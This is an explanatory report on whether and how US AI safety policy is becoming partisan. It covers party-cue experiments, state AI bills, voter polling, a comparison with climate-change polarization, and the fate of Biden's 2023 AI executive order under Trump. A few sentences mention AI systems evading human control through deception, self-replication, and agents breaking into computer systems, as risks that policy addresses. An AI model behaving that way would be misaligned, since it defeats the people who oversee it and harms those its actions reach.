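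Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, tested two versions of this idea separately, in two large experiments with American adults. In one version, people follow cues because they lack information, and in the other, because they don't bother to think. Giving people facts about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but making them think harder did not. The effect of information varied by issue, according to *Policy over party*, a summary from the NOMIS Foundation, one of the researchers' funders. The summary adds that some people may have used the facts to work out what their social group would think. Cues should therefore be strongest on questions that are new, technical and hard to place on the left or right, such as preemption and the licensing of frontier models. The effect of information may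 also explain why the Program for Public Consultation's well-briefed respondents differed so little by party.

A second reason is that the experiments are artificial. They use blunt cues ("Democrats support this bill") and short policy descriptions, while a news article is long and may not mention the parties until well into the text. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, tested 70 real articles about political proposals, each with and without its party cues, on representative samples of 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on readers' opinions of the proposals.

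This is probably the best estimate of how one article affects one reader, and it suggests that a few speeches are unlikely to split the public over AI. But it is a poor guide to the effect of hundreds of articles over several years. It may also understate the effect of party cues on old issues, because many readers already know where the parties stand, even when the article's party labels are removed. Fewer people know the parties' positions on AI, so a similar article about AI might move readers more.

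Some of the experiments fit poorly with Zaller's model. *Reality Bites*, by Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues, reports an experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Cues and arguments pushed people further toward the side their party attachment already favoured, most clearly among voters who knew little about politics. In the bike-lane example, by contrast, attentive people divide first. The two findings are compatible if attentive Swiss voters had already divided before the experiment, but then an experiment late in a campaign can't show who moved first.

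*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) comes closer to testing cues from party leaders against a rival explanation. Democrats and Republicans moved apart on vaccines during the 2010s. They may have done so because they listen to different leaders, or because they process information differently. For instance, Republicans might find claims about vaccine injuries more believable. In the experiment, US adults read accurate information about a new vaccine, misinformation, or misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The researchers registered the design in advance, which prevents them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

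Misinformation made people in both parties think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. The correction reduced this perception only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party, and it worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans. This supports the acceptance half of Zaller's model quite well, since people believed or rejected the same sort of claim depending on who made it.

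However, the effect of reading one article once can't show what drove a decade of change. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions*, which follows the same Americans from 2016 to 2020, raises the objection that Republican leaders were inconsistent about vaccines, so their followers had no clear line to adopt. One possible answer is that people also react against the other side. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula found signs of this on climate change, where cues from Democratic leaders seem to have made Republicans more sceptical. If that is right, one party can polarize an issue on its own by talking about it a lot.

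### Four triggers in state legislatures

Little of this work explains why politicians take distinct positions. The most detailed evidence on AI comes from state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT made the subject famous. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) sent a survey in late 2021 to all 7,355 legislators they could reach, and 129 from 44 states took it. They also examined hearings, speeches and votes on four AI measures that became law: one in Idaho, one in Illinois with a later amendment, and two in Colorado.

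The survey found broad agreement between the parties on general questions. Sixty-five percent of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so the survey could easily have missed a real gap of 10 or 15 points. The large gaps, which appeared on more specific questions, are more trustworthy.

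Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a party fight, including how its supporters define the problem. In 2019 an Idaho Republican, Representative Chaney, proposed a law on software that helps judges decide whether to release people before trial. His first version required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and one witness called the bill a solution in search of a problem. Chaney and his allies then argued that it was unacceptable in itself that nobody could see how the software weighed its inputs. The bill barely got out of committee, but after he dropped the bias requirement and kept public access to the software's documents, both chambers passed it unanimously.

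What a law requires people to do can also make an issue partisan. In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Members of both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to a state agency. The amendment carried no penalties, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

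The survey shows the same division. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, and Republicans were about 31 points less willing to expand the government's expertise in AI. The researchers suspect that early agreement on mild rules was partly illusory, because Democrats may have supported them as a first step toward stricter rules and Republicans as a way to prevent stricter rules.

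The third trigger is which groups join the debate. A 2021 Colorado bill required insurers to test their pricing algorithms for unfair discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year Colorado considered a bill to limit facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses, from a security trade association and the company Clearview AI, opposed it. Some Republicans voted in favour, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

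The last trigger is the established policy area a bill falls into, which political scientists call a subsystem. Criminal justice, insurance and education each have their own committees, lobbies and long-running disputes, and these carry over to AI bills. Democratic legislators were far more likely than Republicans to think that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits in policing (51 percent to 18) and autonomous weapons (65 percent to 29), but the parties differed by only 3 points on self-driving cars. A sponsor can try to choose the area, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so the debate was not only about crime.

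The Colorado comparison is the most informative because it involves the same legislature a year apart. National party leaders can't have taken one position on AI in 2021 and the opposite one in 2022. The legislators seem to have applied old disagreements about business, race and government to a new subject. But the comparison doesn't isolate any one trigger. The insurance bill restricted private companies, while the facial recognition bill restricted the government, which many Republicans would have preferred for that reason regardless of who testified.

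The study covers only measures that became law, so it can't show why bills fail. Those measures also concern bias, privacy and transparency, not catastrophic risk. A frontier safety bill may be less likely to set off the first trigger, because the parties have no long-standing dispute over models escaping human control. It may be more likely to set off the second if it needs a new federal agency to enforce it.

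### When Republicans passed Democrats

The best record of when voters' views on AI changed comes from a survey by one sociologist, reported in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). Since 18 April 2024, Jones has paid 11 Americans a day, chosen at random from a large online panel, to answer a two-minute survey. It asks how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale converted to run from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026, he had 8,551 respondents.

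Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30, which is still slightly positive. It rose at first, then began to fall on 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks. Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidential election, and have remained so since. The two parties' trends differ by more than chance would explain.

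Eleven people a day is about 330 a month, so each party's monthly average comes from about a hundred people, and the exact month of the crossing is uncertain. The panel also isn't perfectly representative of the country. But the direction of the change fits Pew's surveys, in which Republicans stopped being the more worried party sometime between 2023 and 2025.

Jones offers three possible reasons for the crossing but doesn't claim to know which is right. Republicans may have liked AI more as it became more commercial. Democrats may have come to associate it with Elon Musk, who had joined Trump's side. Or people may feel better about a powerful technology when their own party is about to control the government. Only the Musk explanation resembles an elite cue, and even that doesn't require anyone to have told Democrats what to think about AI policy. The third explanation would produce the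 same crossing even if no politician had mentioned AI.

Other patterns in his data have little to do with party. Support fell faster among younger people than older ones. Men were consistently more supportive than women, by about 0.67 points on average. People who like taking risks were much more supportive than people who avoid risk. The odds that respondents mentioned water or electricity when explaining their answers rose about sixfold per year. A theory of party cues predicts none of this, although the complaints about electricity could easily become partisan later if one party adopted them.

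### Why voters had not split by 2024

Just before the 2024 US election, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out what would happen if politicians did campaign on AI (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). A control group read nothing. The others read a statement from a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation.

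In the control group, 64 percent already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses as a reason.

The researchers then offered participants a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements each made people 3 to 4 points less willing to sign anything, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. The statements also tended to affect people who had believed the opposite, which pulled opinion toward the middle as optimists became more worried and pessimists less so. The effects did not differ significantly by country or political ideology, and they had disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants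 again about two months later.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties had good reasons not to take up AI as an issue. A populist party gains little from an extreme position if campaigning on it makes voters more moderate. Centre-left parties usually respond to job losses with redistribution, but the pessimistic statement about AI did no more to increase support for redistribution than the optimistic one did. And nobody yet knew who would win and who would lose from AI, so parties didn't know which voters to appeal to.

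This explains 2024 well but is weak evidence about what came later. Because the fictitious politician had no party, the experiment tested arguments about AI without the label that, on Zaller's account, makes people accept or reject them. The same optimistic speech, attributed to Trump, might well have pushed Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The petitions were also about jobs and automation, so the results may not show much about views on safety rules.

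Borwein and colleagues found more potential for conflict in beliefs about the economy. Their article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, which Dolan (2026) summarizes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, draws on a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers asked respondents who would gain and who would lose from AI, then used a statistical method to sort them into four groups by the pattern of their answers. People who thought companies would use AI to replace workers wanted to slow it down or ban some uses. People who thought AI would help workers preferred retraining and education. These beliefs partly matched party preferences, and the researchers think politicians could exploit the difference.

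The two studies are compatible because Borwein and colleagues measured what people already believed, while Battiston and colleagues measured how a speech changed people's beliefs. But a single survey can't show whether people took their economic beliefs from their party or chose their party because it shared them.

### Cues, values or interests?

The evidence for elite cues on AI is mostly circumstantial. Politicians divided before voters did, as they did on race, and the gap among voters is widest when a pollster mentions Trump. The experiments on other issues make it plausible that voters would be especially open to cues on new and technical questions. But there is no evidence on the theory's most distinctive prediction, that the most attentive voters divide first. Jones's survey can't test it because it doesn't measure political attention.

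Prior values explain the partisan gap over regulation better than cues from party leaders do. Surveys by Hatz and colleagues found that in 2022, before ChatGPT and before national leaders had said much about AI, local Republican officials were already much less likely than Democratic ones to support government regulation of AI. They could apply their existing views on regulation without a cue about AI. But values change slowly, so they can't easily explain why Republican voters overtook Democrats in their support for AI within a few months.

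Material interest explains organizations better than voters. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, strongly supported the Idaho bill, and its director helped draft it. Software that lets more people go home before trial threatens those companies' business. Nemčok (2025) found that voters adapt their views on welfare cuts to their party's line, presumably including some voters who lose money from the cuts. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the statements changed people's views of what politicians should do but not their estimates of how likely they were to lose their own jobs.

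Another, simpler explanation for the general decline in support since 2025 is the thermostatic model from political science, in which people want less of something when the government pursues it and more when the government holds back. The Trump administration has promoted AI, so the public might want it to slow down. But Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, sorted 66 measures of opinion by issue and found that the model works only on issues where the parties regularly take opposing sides. If they are right, either AI is already such an issue or the decline has another cause, such as more people encountering AI at work.

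Two findings suggest limits on how far party cues could divide the public over AI. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which people followed their party much less when they learned that it took its position because of lobbyists and donors. AI companies and investors now spend heavily and openly on elections, so voters have reason to suspect that this influences their party's position on AI. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, which is based on two surveys of the same people, shows that cues are less likely to move those who think an issue is important. As more Americans come to care about AI, more of them will hear what their party's leaders think (what Zaller calls reception), but fewer may change their minds because of it (acceptance). Zaller's theory doesn't predict which change will be larger.

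Trump created an unplanned test of three explanations for Republicans' views on AI when he moved from attacking "doomers" in September 2026 to talking of "joint guardrails" with China in November. If Republicans take their views on AI from him, the most attentive of them should have started to become more supportive of safety rules within weeks. If they like AI because their party is in power, they should remain enthusiastic about its development whatever he says about guardrails. If their views come from a general dislike of regulation, neither their support for safety rules nor their enthusiasm for AI development should change much. Jones plans to keep asking 11 people a day until at least June 2027.

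## What does the history of climate change predict for AI?

Climate change is the precedent AI safety advocates most want to avoid. Republican and Democratic voters once agreed about it, but it now divides them as deeply as almost any issue in American politics. *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the issue polarized even though climate campaigners appealed to people's concern for their children and for polar bears. Whether AI will polarize voters too depends on what divided them over climate, and researchers still disagree about that.

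### From no gap to 54 points

Public opinion on AI in 2026 looks a lot like American opinion on global warming and the environment in the 1990s. Global warming became a public issue in the hot summer of 1988, when a few outspoken scientists warned that rapid change might be near, according to AIP's *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980*. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) found virtually no difference in how much Democrats, Republicans and independents worried about it in a 1990 Gallup poll. Congress had split along party lines on environmental votes since at least the 1970s, but the public had not followed. In the 1990s, liberals and conservatives worried about the environment about equally and differed more over spending and taxes to protect it.

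Gallup has also asked for decades whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The table combines figures from Guber, from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public’s Views* (2011), and from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, which reports the March 2026 poll.

| Year | Democrats who say the effects have begun | Republicans who say so | Gap | Source |
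|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | 1 | Guber |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | Gallup |

About two-thirds of the growth in the partisan gap between 2001 and 2010 came from a fall in the share of Republicans who believed warming had begun, and most of that fall came after 2007. Since 2010 the Republican share has hardly moved, and the gap has grown because more Democrats believe warming has begun.

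The gap on policy is just as wide. In March 2026, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans told Pew they supported more federal action. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that this gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has measured it.

Despite polarization, 44 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change in 2026, close to the highest figure since 1989, even though only 6 percent of Republicans did. But climate policy now changes when the White House changes parties. Trump's second administration quickly reversed earlier administrations' measures.

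### Kyoto, Gore and cap-and-trade

In the autumn of 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, which governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. Prominent Republicans said they doubted there was a problem, and business groups bought advertisements. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, surveyed one national sample of 688 Americans just before this debate and another of 725 just after it.

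Average opinion barely changed. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, the researchers' summary in Resources, reports that before the debate 77 percent thought the world had probably been warming, and afterwards 79 percent did. But the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans grew from 4 points to 17, because strong Democrats moved toward Clinton's position. The gap on whether the world would warm in future grew from 8 points to 21, because strong Republicans moved away from Clinton's position. The samples were small and strong partisans were only a fraction of them, so any one of these changes could be partly chance. But the gap widened on all four questions that the summary breaks down by party.

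Nearly all of the division came from people who said they knew little about global warming. Their gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20, while the gap among people who said they knew more grew from 9 to 11. This fits badly with the idea that attentive voters divide most, unless the better informed had already begun to divide before the first survey, as their initial 9-point gap suggests. The pattern was different in the following decade. McCright and Dunlap pooled ten years of Gallup polls and found a gap of about 42 points among people who said they understood global warming very well, and 18 points among everyone else. Republicans who claimed to understand it best were the least likely to think warming had begun.

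Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, lost the 2000 presidential election and then became the best-known climate campaigner in the world, with the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006 and a share of the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. Yearly Gallup figures give only weak support to the idea, which Guber finds tempting, that he emboldened the opposition. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun rose slightly around the time of the film, from 41 percent in 2005 to 46 percent in 2007. It fell to 42 percent in 2008 and 32 percent in 2009, when Gore's campaign was no longer new and Barack Obama had just taken office. The country was also in a deep recession, and Democratic belief fell by 8 points that year too, so not all of the Republican drop was partisan. Democratic belief later recovered.

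During Obama's first two years, Congress fought over cap-and-trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. The House passed a bill in 2009, with a few Republican votes making up for the more than one in six Democrats who opposed it. The Senate never passed one, and Skocpol (2013) examined why in *Naming the Problem*. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the bill's main backer, the United States Climate Action Partnership, worked with businesses and counted on them to bring Republican votes. It put much more effort into deals in Congress than into its own supporters around the country.

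By then those Republican votes were no longer available. According to Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013), Skocpol dates the change to 2007, when the UN's climate panel published a major report. Fox News covered the report neutrally at first, but it began attacking climate science that same night, and its attacks grew over the following months. Think tanks, bloggers and talk radio hosts joined in. In the 2010 elections, scepticism about climate change became a test of loyalty for Republican candidates.

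### What divided the voters?

McCright and Dunlap emphasize organized denial. They describe a countermovement of conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians, supported by oil and coal companies, that formed after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. It promoted a few scientists who disputed the mainstream view, and reporters who felt obliged to present both sides gave these scientists more attention than their work had earned.

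This campaign certainly existed and had money. Brulle's *Institutionalizing delay* identified 91 organizations with a combined annual income of just over $900 million between 2003 and 2010, of which he could trace $64 million a year to foundations. A later study by Brulle, Loy and colleagues, summarized by the research network CSSN, put the countermovement's funding at $357 million in 2003 and $808 million in 2018, with 74 percent of contributions coming from donors who could not be identified. But a think tank that disputes global warming usually works on taxes and schools as well, so its total income overstates what it spends on climate. Donation totals also don't show that anyone changed their mind. In 1998, several years into the campaign, Republican voters were as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun. If the campaign changed their views later, it was probably by supplying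 arguments to politicians and broadcasters they already trusted.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, offers better evidence about those politicians and broadcasters. Conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both climate science and evolution. If a general distrust of science were the reason, following the news should affect both doubts about equally. Tesler found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Opinion on climate also varied with how much ideological argument people heard from leaders, across time, across countries and in an experiment.

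Republicans may also have been reacting against Democrats. To test this, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014, with a yearly version going back to 1986. They used software to count messages from each party in news coverage. *Party Cues in the News* reports that scepticism rose and fell with these messages, and that it was more strongly associated with Democratic messages than Republican ones, including among Republican voters. A survey experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online supported this conclusion.

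The experiment is important because the polls alone can't separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of other events at the time. Democrats talk most about climate when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when industry and Republican leaders fight hardest.

The evidence is strongest that voters followed, or reacted against, prominent partisans. There is weaker evidence on why Republican leaders changed their position, though money and organized denial probably had most of their effect on that change.

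This would also explain why the American gap is so unusual. Tesler's comparison across countries suggests that conservatives reject climate science only where leaders give them a reason to. McCright and Dunlap cite research showing that American newspapers were more likely than those in other rich countries to present the science as uncertain. A reader replying to the LessWrong essay cites a British poll in which supporters of Reform UK, a party well to the right, were about evenly split on climate action. This is a single poll, but few Republican electorates would be so evenly split.

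### Does AI meet the same conditions?

The climate case suggests several warning signs, beginning with the proposed remedy. Emissions cuts meant regulation, higher energy costs and a binding treaty, all of which conservatives disliked for reasons unrelated to climate. Experiments have found that people reject evidence of a problem when they object to its solutions, according to UCSB Geography's *American Opinions about the Cause of Climate Change Based on Politics*. Kafka and Campbell call a related effect "solution spillover". *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About* explains that people who keep hearing about an issue alongside one ideology's solution may eventually stop thinking the issue matters.

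Modest AI safety laws don't meet this condition very well. A law that binds a handful of developers requires nothing of an ordinary Republican household, whereas climate policy threatened to raise its electricity bill. Most Republicans also say they want more regulation of AI. An international treaty is much closer to Kyoto, and most Republicans in the Fox News poll preferred the United States to make AI rules on its own. A worldwide halt to frontier training would meet the condition fully.

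So far, no leading Democrat is as closely identified with AI safety as Al Gore was with climate change. Senator Bernie Sanders is one of the loudest voices on extinction risk, but the same LessWrong discussion lists Republicans who are seriously worried about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis. This could change quickly. Merkley and Stecula's results suggest that the danger comes from how much Democrats talk about an issue, and leading Democrats began demanding new restrictions in November 2026. A Democratic presidential nominee who made AI safety a main theme in 2028 would fill Gore's role.

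AI meets that condition, because the industry has a lot of money at stake and has spent heavily on politics. The usual reply is that AI companies, unlike oil companies, warn the public about their own product. They do, and this gives conservatives a warning that doesn't come from Democrats or activists.

But corporate support for AI safety may protect it from partisan backlash less than it seems to. After Kyoto, many fossil fuel companies, with the notable exception of ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science and began to advertise their environmental virtues, which angered conservative activists. Other businesses joined the partnership behind cap-and-trade but could not win enough votes to pass it. Corporate support did not outweigh party loyalty. David Sacks's talk of blackmail by the AI labs suggests how Republicans could dismiss corporate warnings again.

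Partisan media also exist already, though conservative outlets have not settled on one position about AI. Jacobson and colleagues cite an analysis of facial recognition coverage up to 2022, which found that left-leaning outlets emphasized the risks, while right-leaning ones promoted the security benefits and warned about authoritarian abuse by foreign powers. But The American Conservative has published the populist right's fears about AI. Fox News's first story about the UN climate report was neutral, so conservative outlets could converge on one position within months.

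AI seems to differ most from climate change in how soon people can see its effects. In 1980, scientists expected warming to become evident around 2000, and voters could not yet see it for themselves. People can already see deepfakes, data centers and AI agents that break into computer systems. However, visible harms do not necessarily unite people. Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) found that 8 in 10 Democrats but only a third of Republicans said they had personally experienced the effects of climate change, though both groups had lived through the same decade of weather. If an AI system contributed to a disaster, Democrats and Republicans might disagree about whether AI was to blame. Loss of control, the harm that safety advocates fear most, also remains a forecast, as warming was in 1988.

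AI also differs from climate change in that many conservatives distrust large technology companies, while few objected to oil and coal. This distrust gives Republican politicians their own reason to regulate AI. More than half of Republicans also oppose a new data center in their own area, which has no close parallel in the climate case either. But conservatives' distrust may be fading for AI companies, since OpenAI's reputation is now clearly better among Republicans than among Democrats.

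Rivalry with China works against AI safety advocates. Opponents of climate treaties could argue that American sacrifices were pointless if China kept burning coal. Opponents of AI safety rules have a stronger argument, that delay would give China a military advantage, and Trump's voters are especially receptive to it. Trump can also weaken that argument, as he did in November when he talked of cooperation with China.

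### When would the split come, and what would show that it won't?

If AI followed the climate timetable, with 2023 in place of 1988, its equivalent of the Kyoto Protocol would come in 2032 and a 41-point partisan gap in 2045. Those dates are not a reliable basis for planning. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a veteran of climate campaigns, warns that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn the same lessons because some of the risks could develop much faster.

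Democrats and Republicans are already further apart on AI policy than they were on climate policy before the Kyoto Protocol. In September 1997, strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by only 4 points on whether the government should limit air pollution by businesses. In 2026 the partisan gap on AI regulation was between 13 and 22 points, even though those polls included people with weaker party ties, who usually differ less. The partisan gap in worry about AI is roughly what it was for climate then, with little or no gap in most surveys.

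If AI follows the climate precedent, worry about it will split by party once a president and the other party's leaders take opposite sides on a specific, prominent measure, however many years that takes. That could happen over a federal frontier AI law in 2027 or during the 2028 presidential campaign. The gap in worry between the two parties' strong partisans should then grow by ten points or more within a few months, mostly among people who know little about AI, while the national average hardly changes. Some years later, Republicans who say they understand AI best should be the least worried.

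Republican opinion on climate has not recovered since 2010, so a gap that opened over AI might not close. Politicians may be more flexible than voters. American University's *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* (2025) describes two views of the division among leaders. One is that climate beliefs have become part of political identity, and the other is that politicians widen the divide when events make it useful to them. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of floor speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that attention to climate changed with news and outside events, which fits the second view a little better. If that view holds for AI, leaders could narrow their differences after a serious incident, but their voters might not follow.

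A Pew question with unchanged wording would fairly test the climate analogy. If the parties' leaders have fought openly over a major AI safety bill by the end of 2028, and Democrats and Republicans still differ by less than 10 points in how concerned they are about AI, the analogy's main prediction will have failed. If the leaders never take opposite sides, the analogy will remain untested, and advocates will have avoided the problem either way.

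Trade and immigration may be better comparisons than climate change. In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders (2026) describes AI as an issue that splits both parties from within. In *AIPolitics 19*, he expects it to become a partisan issue as trade and immigration did, by activating disagreements people already have. One commenter on the LessWrong essay similarly expects a division between nationalists and internationalists. If they are right, the largest gaps in the next few years will be inside the Republican Party, between voters who side with the tech right and those who side with the populist right, and polls that report only party averages won't show them.

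## How did US federal AI safety policy come to be identified with one party?

Joe Biden, a Democrat, issued the first binding federal rules on frontier AI without Congress. He signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump's officials kept and renamed part of the safety work that Biden's officials had started, and expanded it in 2026. The word "safety" became much more partisan than the practice of testing models for dangerous abilities.

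### What Biden's order required

Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out eight principles. The first is safety and security. The others concern competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership.

The strictest safety provision was a reporting rule for large training runs. It required the Commerce Department to demand information from any company developing, or planning to develop, a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the department set its own thresholds, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure ARI's 2026 blueprint also uses. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

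Owners also had to report very large computing clusters, those that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about eleven and a half days.

Companies had to tell the government what models they were training, how they protected them from theft, and who held the weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs. They also had to report how the models did in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm. Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or self-replication. They did not have to pass a test or ask permission to release a model. The order's definition of a covered model included the danger that it might evade human control through deception, so the advocates'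 central fear was now part of federal policy.

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He used a separate emergency law to order a rule that would have required cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model. The cloud rule built on an order Trump issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

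The provisions on civil rights, work and privacy had almost nothing to do with frontier training. One section told federal agencies to look for discrimination by AI in sentencing, policing, welfare benefits, hiring and housing, and its guiding principle cited an earlier Biden order on racial equity. Another asked for a report on AI's effects on the labour market and for advice to employers, and its principle endorsed collective bargaining. The privacy principle was the least partisan, and warned about chilling First Amendment rights, which conservatives also worry about. Biden could have left out all these provisions without changing the reporting rule, but because they were in the same order, a later president could cancel the rule and the provisions together.

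### What the opponents objected to

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it. In the same sentence, which Lovelace (2024) quotes, he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Biden's order did not authorize censorship. It probably came closest when it counted disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use and called for labels on AI-generated content.

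The platform the Republican Party adopted in July 2024 had two sentences on AI, neither of which mentioned catastrophic risk. In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In the second, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

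In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute argues that Biden's sweeping unilateral order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed bipartisan momentum toward legislation. He may be right about the Senate or about particular bills, but the House formed a bipartisan AI task force in 2024, after Biden had signed the order.

Some hostility was aimed at the AI safety advocates themselves. When Trump revoked the order, Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated on social media the end of what "the AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place", according to The Washington Times (2025). "Decels" is an insulting term for people who want to slow AI down. But Gourley was speaking for himself, and Trump gave other reasons in his orders.

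### What went and what stayed in 2025

Trump revoked the AI order along with many others, cancelling 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day by his own count in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) justifies the whole list by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and does not explain why the AI order is included. The AI order is listed between one on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The list also includes the racial equity order that Biden's AI order had cited.

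The explanation came three days later in a replacement order. According to its text in the Federal Register (2025), AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and officials had 180 days to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that goal, but could keep the rest. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) mainly criticizes burdensome requirements and government control. Fortune (2025) linked the order's language to Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI" and quoted ARI's executive director, who called the order a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy.

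The US AI Safety Institute survived the review. The Biden administration had set it up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he kept the centre's job much the same. It would reach voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models for hidden back doors and resist foreign regulation of American companies.

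The ARI statement *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes MacKenzie welcoming the change as the same core mission under a new name. ARI had reason to sound pleased because it wanted the centre to survive, but Republicans in Congress also accepted the continuity. In January 2026 the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI's testing without criticism and noted that the centre had begun under Biden as the AI Safety Institute.

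Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces much of it with comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which objects to what might have come next as much as to the reporting rule itself. It directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also calls for enforceable screening when federally funded researchers order synthetic DNA, on the grounds that voluntary promises were not enough, and gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Caleb Withers, one of the commentators, notes that it had at first been unclear whether CAISI would survive.

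On the same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and it calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI". It applies only to government purchases, and companies can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model.

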